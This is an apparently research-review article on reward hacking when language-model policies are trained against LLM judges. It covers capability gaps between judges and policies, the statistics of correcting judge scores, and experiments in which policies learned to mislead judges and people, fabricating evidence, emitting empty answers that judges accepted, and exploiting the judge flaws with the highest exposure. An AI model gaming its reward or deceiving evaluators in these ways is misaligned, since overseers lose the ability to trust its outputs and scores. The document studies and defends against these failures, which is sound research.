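Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies directly against gpt-oss-120b and saw no comparable collapse. The policy's score on HealthBench was still rising at the last checkpoint. Their judge graded each criterion in a rubric separately, which may explain the difference. A refusal can't easily satisfy a criterion that requires a particular fact, whereas a single overall score leaves more room for persuasion. The difference could instead come from the base model, since their main policy was a Qwen2.5 model.

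### Catching it without asking the judge

Reading the answers is the simplest safeguard. If a tenth of a policy's answers use a deceptive strategy, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. A sudden late rise in the gold score is a good reason to read more. Researchers can also count refusals of harmless requests, which would have risen sharply in the Llama policy's case. The deletion test for self-praise would work here too, with the judge grading only the part addressed to the user.

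Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In their runs, the measure correlated with the scores from their three-model panel at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. A policy cannot influence this measure by persuading a judge, but the measure has so far been tested only against judges' scores, so it is unknown whether it would still work when a policy has fooled those judges.

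Liu and colleagues recommend continually strengthening judges by training them on adversarial answers, updating their prompts and rubrics, and combining several judges. This should block the tricks researchers have already found. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may simply end up with a better-hidden form of reward hacking. If the updated judge is also the gold judge, its scores can't show whether this has happened, so someone still has to check a sample of the answers independently.

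## What happens when the policy is as capable as the judge?

Most overoptimization experiments pair a small policy with a much larger judge. Developers training the most capable models can't do this, because they have no stronger model to use as the judge. Once the policy is as accurate as the judge, the judge's scores can level off or fall while the answers keep improving. Correcting those scores requires at least half as many true labels as would be needed to measure quality without a judge. But a model can sometimes grade answers to problems it can't solve, so a judge that is no better than the policy at the task may still be useful.

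### Three gaps in ability

A "stronger judge" can mean one that is better than the policy at doing the task (the solving gap), better than the policy at checking answers (the checking gap), or better than another judge at grading (the gap between judges).

A judge that is much better than the policy at solving the task can compare the policy's answer with a better one of its own. This advantage gives little protection against persuasion, since an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable model.

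The checking gap, the difference between how well the judge and the policy check answers, matters when a developer chooses a judge. If the policy checks answers better than the judge does, a copy of the policy would make a better judge. But the checking gap would then be zero, however capable the model is.

Whether the gold score can reveal the training judge's mistakes depends on how much better the gold judge is. If it is no better, it may accept the same bad answers, and the two scores will then agree even as quality falls.

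### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A judge can also confirm the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. To reject an answer, it needs to find only one serious error, and when comparing two answers, it can start where they disagree.

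Checking is harder when a good answer must contain no errors. A judge that assesses each step of a proof correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets every step of a 100-step proof right only 37% of the time. A program may work on every obvious input and fail on a rare one. Checking a fact stated without evidence requires already knowing it, so checking is as hard as answering. Omissions are similarly hard to catch, because finding them requires working out what a complete answer would include.

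### Can judges grade what they can't solve?

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared the two abilities directly. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the ones it got right only some of the time. This gave them 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors.

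Four models judged the pairs and also tried to solve the problems themselves. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
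| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The original appears to swap Llama's solving scores for maths and reasoning. It prints 63.3% for maths, but no whole number of correct answers out of 56 problems gives that percentage, whereas 38 correct answers give 67.9%. The table here uses 67.9% for maths.

Overall, the models were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving problems. All four were better at judging than solving in maths, though Llama only slightly, and all four were much worse at judging in coding. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to spot than faults in code. The maths and coding sets have only 56 and 42 problems, so the individual scores are rough.

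However, similar percentages don't mean similar ability. A judge that picked an answer at random and stuck with it in both orders would score 50%, while guessing rarely solves a hard problem. GPT-4o's 56.6% is therefore weak evidence that it could tell the answers apart. Judges can also score below 50% by choosing different answers when the order is swapped, as Gemini may have done on the coding problems.

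Judges seem to have particular trouble with problems they solve only some of the time. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's dropped only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude wrote both answers in every pair, so self-preference can't explain its drop. Whatever made Claude unreliable at solving those problems probably also made it unreliable at checking them. A developer who uses a copy of the policy as its judge may have the same problem.

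A judge could check better than an equally capable policy by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 70.6% of pairs correctly at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. Specialized training may help too, since a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary Llama model as a judge. Part of that difference arises because a reward model scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't change with the order of the answers.

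These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current judges would probably score much higher on the same pairs. Testing whether current models still judge only about as well as they solve problems would require new problems that they find difficult.

### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer can reduce grading a hard problem to a simple comparison. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88), and according to the paper, grading with these materials didn't require specialized legal knowledge.

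Language models can also grade well when given reference answers. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) had the correct answers in its prompt, and its verdicts matched a person's on 98.0% of factual questions with one answer and 99.3% of those with several. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in long tasks, used Qwen3-32B to grade answers from GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In a sample of 300, 92.7% of its verdicts matched those of people who had the reference answers. None of these studies had the judge grade the same answers without a reference, so they don't measure how much the reference helped.

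A judge may also reject correct answers that lack detail. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the language model grader accepted 62.1%. The grader accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, some of them because they were not specific enough. A policy that learned to add the expected details could raise its score by up to 11 points without getting any more questions right.

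Giving a judge reference answers also doesn't make it safe to train against. Su's policy fooled GPT-4o even though GPT-4o had the reference answers. For an essay or a piece of advice, a reference is only one of many good answers.

### How many true labels can a judge replace?

A researcher who doesn't trust a judge's scores can correct them with a sample of true labels, from experts or an answer key. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the policy's answers are, using the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

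The usual correction for the judge's errors is prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large sample of answers, and people label a smaller sample that the judge also grades. The estimate is the judge's average score on the large sample plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the smaller one. If the judge accepts 82% of the large sample, and people score the smaller sample 8 points higher than the judge does, the estimate is 90%. More verdicts make the 82% more precise but not the 8 points, which requires more human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula with a separate term for each.

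A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. In large samples, it is at least as precise as using the true labels alone. The method can still do badly with very few labels, so the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this refined version under their assumptions. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most

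1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true score and the judge's verdict. They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the policy's accuracy. The factor is therefore at most 2.

Suppose the policy gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The most informative judge with this accuracy rejects all 10 wrong answers, so its 10 mistakes are all rejections of right ones. It accepts 80 answers, all of them right, and rejects 20, half of them right. Knowing the verdict reduces the average variance in an answer's correctness from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, a factor of 1.8. When the policy and judge are equally accurate, the factor in this best case is twice their accuracy, so it approaches 2 only as their accuracy approaches 100%.

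The table compares this judge with three others that are also correct 90% of the time. Without a judge, it takes 900 labels to estimate the policy's accuracy with a standard error of one point. The last column assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as the policy improves.

| Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Accuracy according to the judge (%) | Labels needed with the judge | Rise in judge's score if true accuracy rises 5 points |
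|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9 | 80 | 500 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 82 | 549 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 94.4 | 90 | 722 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 98.9 | 98 | 867 | 0.4 |

Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge is useful. The judge in the third row gives the correct accuracy, but only because its errors cancel, and a researcher would need labels to know that they do. The judge in the last row accepts nearly everything, so it saves almost no labelling and its score would look flat even if the policy improved substantially.

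### Where the limit applies

The limit assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that researchers have no other information about the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives graded scores. Sampling each subject separately could help if the judge is stronger than the policy in some of them. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

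The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer errors than the policy. With half as many errors, the factor can be as high as 4. The legal grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers while GPT-4o got 72.0% right, which gives a factor of about 2.3. Good reference answers or longer reasoning could therefore make a judge much more useful, even if it can't solve more problems than the policy.

The limit usually doesn't apply near a win rate of 50%, because most judges agree with people more than half the time. The reduction in human labels may still be small. AlpacaFarm's evaluation pool agreed with the human majority on 65% of comparisons. If its errors are symmetric and the win rate is 50%, ρ is 0.3 and the pool reduces the labels needed by only 9%.

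In tests with real judges, the best possible factor was usually below 2. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where expert preferences served as the ground truth, GPT-4's factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

Researchers may be able to get better estimates by using what they know about a judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers. This could reduce the number of labels needed if the rates hold for the policy under test, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for every model. Training can also change those rates.

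### How a better policy can get a lower score

Once the policy overtakes the judge, the judge's scores can also fall while the policy is still improving. Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. The policy first learns the questions that the judge gets right, then the rest. As it learns the rest, its accuracy rises but its score falls, because its correct answers no longer match the judge's wrong ones.

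| Policy's correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 60 | 90 |
| 70 | 100 |
| 80 | 90 |
| 90 | 80 |

Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 questions right and accepts only answers that match its own, and suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer as the judge whenever both are wrong. When the policy gets 60 of the judge's 70 right, the judge accepts those 60 and the 30 that both get wrong, for a score of 90. The score reaches 100 when the policy gets the same 70 right as the judge. When the policy improves to 90 right, the judge accepts the 70 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong, but rejects the 20 that only the policy gets right, so the score falls to 80. The score rises and then falls, as it would under overoptimization, although the policy improves throughout.

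Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that grades against its own answers ranks better models lower on yes/no questions, provided each model is right whenever the judge is. They illustrate the effect on MMLU by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers and then grading against GPT-4's answers instead of the real ones. The corrected versions ranked below the original. In a more realistic test, grading against Llama 3 70B's answers scrambled the order of ten leading models but didn't fully reverse it. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact. For ranking, it therefore matters most whether the judge's mistakes depend on which model it is grading.

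Most judges read the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, and a good argument may lead them to accept an answer they wouldn't have reached, which should weaken the effect. The effect seems most likely when the judge writes its own answer first, as Arena-Hard's instructions require for hard prompts. That step can help the judge detect a false excuse, but it may also lead the judge to reject correct answers it couldn't find.

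### A weak training judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of the gap between judges by changing only the training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, then did the same with 19,806 science prompts. Their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the gold reward, which counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed it was.

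Before training, they measured how often each candidate judge agreed with the panel's majority on the original policy's answers. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of all criteria that the judge accepted but the majority rejected.

| Training judge | Medical agreement (%) | Medical, wrongly accepted (%) | Science agreement (%) | Science, wrongly accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
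| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

Model size is a poor predictor of grading ability here. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model graded nearly as well as the 120-billion-parameter one, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrongly accepted about a third of all criteria.

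During training, the reward from GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, rose sharply, but the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. When gpt-oss-120b was the training judge, its reward and the panel's rose together. In medicine, the share of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected rose only with GPT-4o mini, from 39% to 65%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o mini and stayed at 19–28% with gpt-oss-120b. These shares are probably underestimates, because one lenient panel member was enough to keep a mistake from being counted.

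The researchers repeated the GPT-4o mini medical run with Qwen2.5 policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Larger policies can presumably solve more of the problems, so the solving gap shrank, but they exploited the judge about as much. This suggests that the training judge's own weaknesses mattered more than its lead over the policy. However, all three policies came from one family, and the repeats used only the weak judge.

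GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b did, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Of 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria, 36.0% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them, for example by naming a drug but not its dose. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. These proportions barely changed during training. A stronger judge may therefore make the same mistakes less often, in which case the panel probably makes some of them too.

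### Checks from outside the panel

The HealthBench results give some support to the panel's scores. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 before declining, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316 at its last checkpoint. But a language model also grades HealthBench, and about three-quarters of the weight in the benchmark's rubrics rewards answers for including something, so HealthBench may share the training rubrics' bias towards longer answers.

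Mahmoud and colleagues' log-probability measure, which uses no judge, showed a similar pattern. It is the average change in an answer's log-probability per token when the rubric is removed from the policy's prompt, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns what the rubric requires. A value of −0.1 means that each token becomes about 10% less likely on average. With GPT-4o mini, the measure peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed, whereas with gpt-oss-120b it kept improving to the last checkpoint. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early.

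Neither check can detect flaws in the rubrics' criteria. The panel models preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original only when they had the rubric. That policy met more of the criteria that reward including something (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of those that check for errors or unwanted content (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

In all four runs, the judges without a rubric rated overall quality lower after training. Using a stronger training judge made the decline much smaller. On a 7-point scale, ratings fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science for the policies trained with GPT-4o mini, but by 0.95 and 0.31 for those trained with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version.

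Each setting had only one training run, and the panel's language models make errors of their own. The panel members matched human experts about as well as experts match each other, scoring 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement. That agreement is high enough to detect GPT-4o mini's large errors, but it is less convincing as support for the small differences between gpt-oss-120b and the panel.

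### What does a plateau mean?

When a gold score levels off, the policy may have stopped improving, or the judge may have stopped detecting improvement. Suppose a judge can check the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and accepts 60% of the answers to the other 30 whether they are right or wrong. Once the policy gets all 70 right, its score is 88, because the judge also accepts 18 of the other 30 answers. If the policy then learned to answer those 30 questions, or got worse at them, its score would still be 88.

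The grading method can also produce a false plateau. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that some methods of reducing judge bias turn moderate differences in quality into ties. A researcher who used such a method to remove a judge's preference for length or formatting might also remove evidence of real progress.

Researchers can test the judge by making some of the later answers worse on purpose. They could insert the kinds of errors that the policy made at earlier checkpoints, without changing the length or style, and have the judge grade both versions. If the scores barely change, researchers can infer little about the policy from the plateau. If the scores drop, the judge can still detect those errors, though it may miss more advanced improvements.

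Researchers can also give the judge reference answers or let it reason for longer. If it then ranks later checkpoints higher, its earlier limits probably caused the plateau. They could run the same test by regrading saved answers with a stronger judge released later. If the scores stay flat, that's weaker evidence that the policy stopped improving, because both judges could miss the same things.

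In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, HealthBench's grader gave another policy a higher score, so the grader hadn't reached the limit of what it could measure. The log-probability measure also stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's reward. These results suggest that the policy being trained really had stopped improving, at least on what the rubrics covered.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented, so more comparisons by the same judge may not help. The paper suggests using a few trusted labels to test any assumption about that preference, or having the judge compare different presentations of the same content. These checks could show whether a late rise in score comes from presentation, or whether a change in presentation is hiding a real improvement.

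True labels are the most direct test, but a small sample may not be enough. Suppose a policy's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. With separate random samples, researchers need about 900 labels at each checkpoint for the difference to equal two standard errors. Using a judge no more accurate than the policy could reduce that number to about 500 at best. Labelling answers to the same prompts at both checkpoints would usually reduce it further.

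## What do tasks with checkable answers reveal about judge scores?

True labels for essays and advice are expensive, but a program can label every response to a maths problem with a known answer at almost no cost. Researchers can therefore measure a judge's errors at every checkpoint instead of estimating them from a few hundred human labels. In such experiments, judges have accepted answers with no content, and policies have learned to produce them. One study also predicted which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. It's less clear how well these results generalize to essays.

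### Comparing a judge with a hidden rule

Researchers choose problems with known answers and train the policy on a judge's verdicts. They also grade the same answers with a rule, usually a program that compares the final answer with the reference. The judge supplies the proxy reward, and the rule the gold reward. The policy never receives the rule's verdicts, so it can't learn the rule's weaknesses. In the best-of-n version, researchers check how often the judge's top-scoring answer is correct. To test a gold judge, they can train the policy against a different judge, then grade the results with both the gold judge and the rule. CHERRL's instruction-following scores were this kind of check, but HealthBench's judged scores weren't.

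Suppose a is the policy's accuracy, t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and f is its false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate is then

P = ta + f(1 − a)

With the error rates from the earlier pass/fail example (t = 90% and f = 20%), a policy with 60% accuracy has a pass rate of 62%. If its wrong answers become more convincing and f rises to 50%, the pass rate reaches 74% with no gain in accuracy.

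Rearranging the formula gives a correction for the judge's errors:

a = (P − f)/(t − f)

Correcting judge scores with error rates measured before training enlarges a false gain that appears later. The table shows how much larger the false gain becomes when the true-positive rate stays at 90%.

| True accuracy (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Judge's pass rate (%) | Accuracy corrected with the original rates (%) |
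|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 62 | 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 74 | 77 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 71 |

In the last row, the policy's accuracy falls by 10 points, but the corrected score rises by 11. Dividing by t − f, which is 0.7 here, enlarges false changes as well as real ones.

False positives distort judge scores most on hard problems, because the policy is wrong more often. A 30-point rise in the judge's false-positive rate adds 27 points to the score of a policy with 10% accuracy, but only 3 points at 90% accuracy.

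Error rates can change even if the policy never trains against the judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites a result in which the false-positive rate of a judge without reference answers was 32% on wrong answers from weak models but 83% on those from strong ones, presumably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes.

A judge's false-positive rate also depends on which problems the policy gets wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers to easy problems and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones. If the policy's mistakes are evenly split between the two, the overall false-positive rate is 30%. Once the policy has learned the easy problems, all its mistakes are on hard ones and the rate rises to 50%, even though its wrong answers to hard problems are no more deceptive than before. Researchers can avoid this effect by comparing checkpoints only on problems that both got wrong.

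### An early test with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison with people as the judges. They trained 7-billion-parameter models, small for the time, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the second it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. An answer key showed whether the chosen answers were right, and a full set of unit tests, averaging 34 per problem, showed whether the programs worked.

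The policies were trained with PPO on cheaper rewards meant to resemble human approval. For the questions, the rewards came from two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest unit tests. This unit-test reward imitated the evaluators well, correlating with their verdicts almost as strongly as they correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

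| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Rise in evaluators' error rate (points) | Rise in false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 7.4 | 23.5 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators' overall error rate on that task reached 58.5%, worse than guessing between the two options.

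The trained policies invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. If human approval had been the gold reward, all three runs would have looked successful. The evaluators had little time, so careful experts might have done better, but most preference data also comes from people working quickly.

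### Judges that accept empty answers

Model judges can make much simpler mistakes, even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was comparing the policy's answers with reference answers, and the policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. According to *Checking the Checkers*, about 94% of the outputs were the same opening phrase with no solution after it.

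The formula shows why the policy would settle on this. A policy that never solves a problem has zero accuracy, so its pass rate equals the judge's false-positive rate. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the most successful of these empty answers 91% of the time. Repeating that answer earned more reward than a policy would get by solving 60% of the problems.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such answers, each consisting of punctuation, blank space or a stock opening, on five sets of questions. The table shows the results alongside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human labels. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one of the judges, Master-RM-7B, to resist this exploit.

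| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers (%) | Empty answers accepted, average (%) | Empty answers accepted, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o. Tests that use ordinary answers can't reveal this flaw because those answers are almost never empty. A larger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was much harder to fool than the 72-billion-parameter one.

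Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better on maths, cutting the larger model's rate on the school maths problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the question itself and comparing its own solution with the reference. This fix suits tasks where a judge only has to compare two answers, but many other tasks make no sense without the question.

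Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 truncated answers labelled as incorrect. The added answers nearly eliminated the flaw without reducing accuracy on ordinary answers. But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the model, so they don't show whether a policy would find another flaw to exploit.

Some newer judges are much harder to fool this way. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on 14 kinds of worthless answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted even the most successful kind on only 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems and each of the others on at most 3.2%. So a judge that accepts few worthless answers on average can still have one flaw large enough to ruin a training run.

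### A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge that grades ordinary answers better is also better for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO. A rule graded each answer first, and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters then checked only the answers the rule rejected.

An ordinary small reasoning model worked well as the second judge. The policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when the rule worked alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small model to check answers. Among answers that the rule had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy learned to exploit it. The judge's reward kept rising after the gold reward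 no longer rose with it, and the best benchmark score was only 55.6%.

The gold reward in that comparison came from GPT-4o. Its verdicts had closely matched people's on 1,000 ordinary answers, but Zhao and colleagues found that it also accepts some empty answers. The gold curve may therefore understate the damage. The benchmark scores are better evidence, though small differences between single runs could be due to chance.

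How easily a judge can be exploited seems to depend more on its type than on its accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that trivial patterns easily fooled every judge that writes out its reasoning before a verdict. Judges trained to output only a verdict were much harder to fool, and training a policy against one of them produced no exploit. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that on open-ended prompts, policies always exploited the judges that output only a score. The judge in Huang's experiment had a reference answer and a single comparison to make, which probably made it much harder to persuade.

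### Which flaw will the policy find?

Lyu and colleagues predicted the first exploit from each pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training. They calculated exposure by multiplying the rate at which the policy produces the pattern by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and then by the 256 answers in each training step.

To measure both shares before training, they showed each judge one example of every pattern on 471 problems and sampled the policy 4,000 times for each set of training problems. Of the 14 patterns, 13 came from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. They planted the patterns through fine-tuning because the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly ever produced them naturally (in 19 of 174,760 answers). Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these rates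 across three versions of the policy, so a pattern rare in one version was common in another. This separated how often the policy used a pattern from how often the judge accepted it.

The 36 main runs were:

- 24 runs with four judges, three versions of the policy, and either hard or easy problems
- 9 runs with three further judges on hard problems
- 3 control runs without planted patterns

The policy was trained only on the judge's reward. Every ten steps, a rule-based checker hidden from the policy graded 200 answers. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of answers that used it and fooled the judge despite being wrong rose by at least 5 percentage points in two checks in a row. In a hand check of 200 answers, the checker had made five mistakes, each time marking a correct answer wrong because of its format.

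Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 runs with exploitation. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified it in six of those runs, and the policy's production rate alone in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 became established in the main runs.

Six further runs tested the idea with only two planted patterns, which made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Two of those runs, with the same judge, show how it works:

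| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers (%) | Accepted by the judge (%) | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1 | 61 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.6 | 90 | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.4 | 90 | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.9 | 30 | 1.43 | No |

Pattern B was the judge's bigger weakness, but it lost the first run because the policy rarely used it. It won the second run even though the policy used pattern C more. The prediction was right in all six runs. In four other runs, the researchers used the rule to block one pattern, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure predicted the next winner in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate alone didn't predict it in any.

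Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited pattern at random from the 24 runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time. The false-positive rate alone does so 94% of the time, so auditing only the judge is still useful. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original version (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three hard-problem runs, compared with one for the original.

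All 12 cases were on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for the easy ones. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on both sets, but GRPO gave an accepted pattern about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems. The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, which might explain part of the gap.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the losing pattern later replaced the winner, even though its initial exposure was below 1.9. The judge accepted the losing pattern more often, and the policy was still producing it. Blocking only the pattern with the highest exposure may therefore delay exploitation without preventing it.

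These results come from controlled experiments, so developers should be cautious about applying them directly. Without the planted patterns, no run showed exploitation within 300 steps. The policy was small, all the problems had whole-number answers, and the 12 cases came from only three starting policies. A larger policy might develop a pattern that no audit includes.

The same audit could help someone choose a gold judge. If the training judge and the gold judge both accept the pattern with the highest exposure, the gold score will probably rise as the policy exploits it, but if the gold judge rejects that pattern, the gold score should fall. In Lyu and colleagues' data, one judge accepted the pattern with the single opening phrase on 61% of problems, while another, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4%.

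### When the rule is wrong

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. Huang and colleagues tested three common maths checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, so the problem may grow as policies improve.

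If the rule used to check answers rejects some correct ones, a policy can appear to be exploiting the judge when it is only becoming more accurate. Suppose the rule rejects 14% of correct answers, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of format. When the policy's accuracy is 60%, the rule rejects 48.4 of every 100 answers, of which 8.4 are correct and 40 are wrong. The judge accepts about 15.6 of these 48.4 answers, so its false-positive rate appears to be 32%. When accuracy reaches 80%, the apparent rate rises to 45%, even though the judge and the quality of the wrong answers haven't changed.

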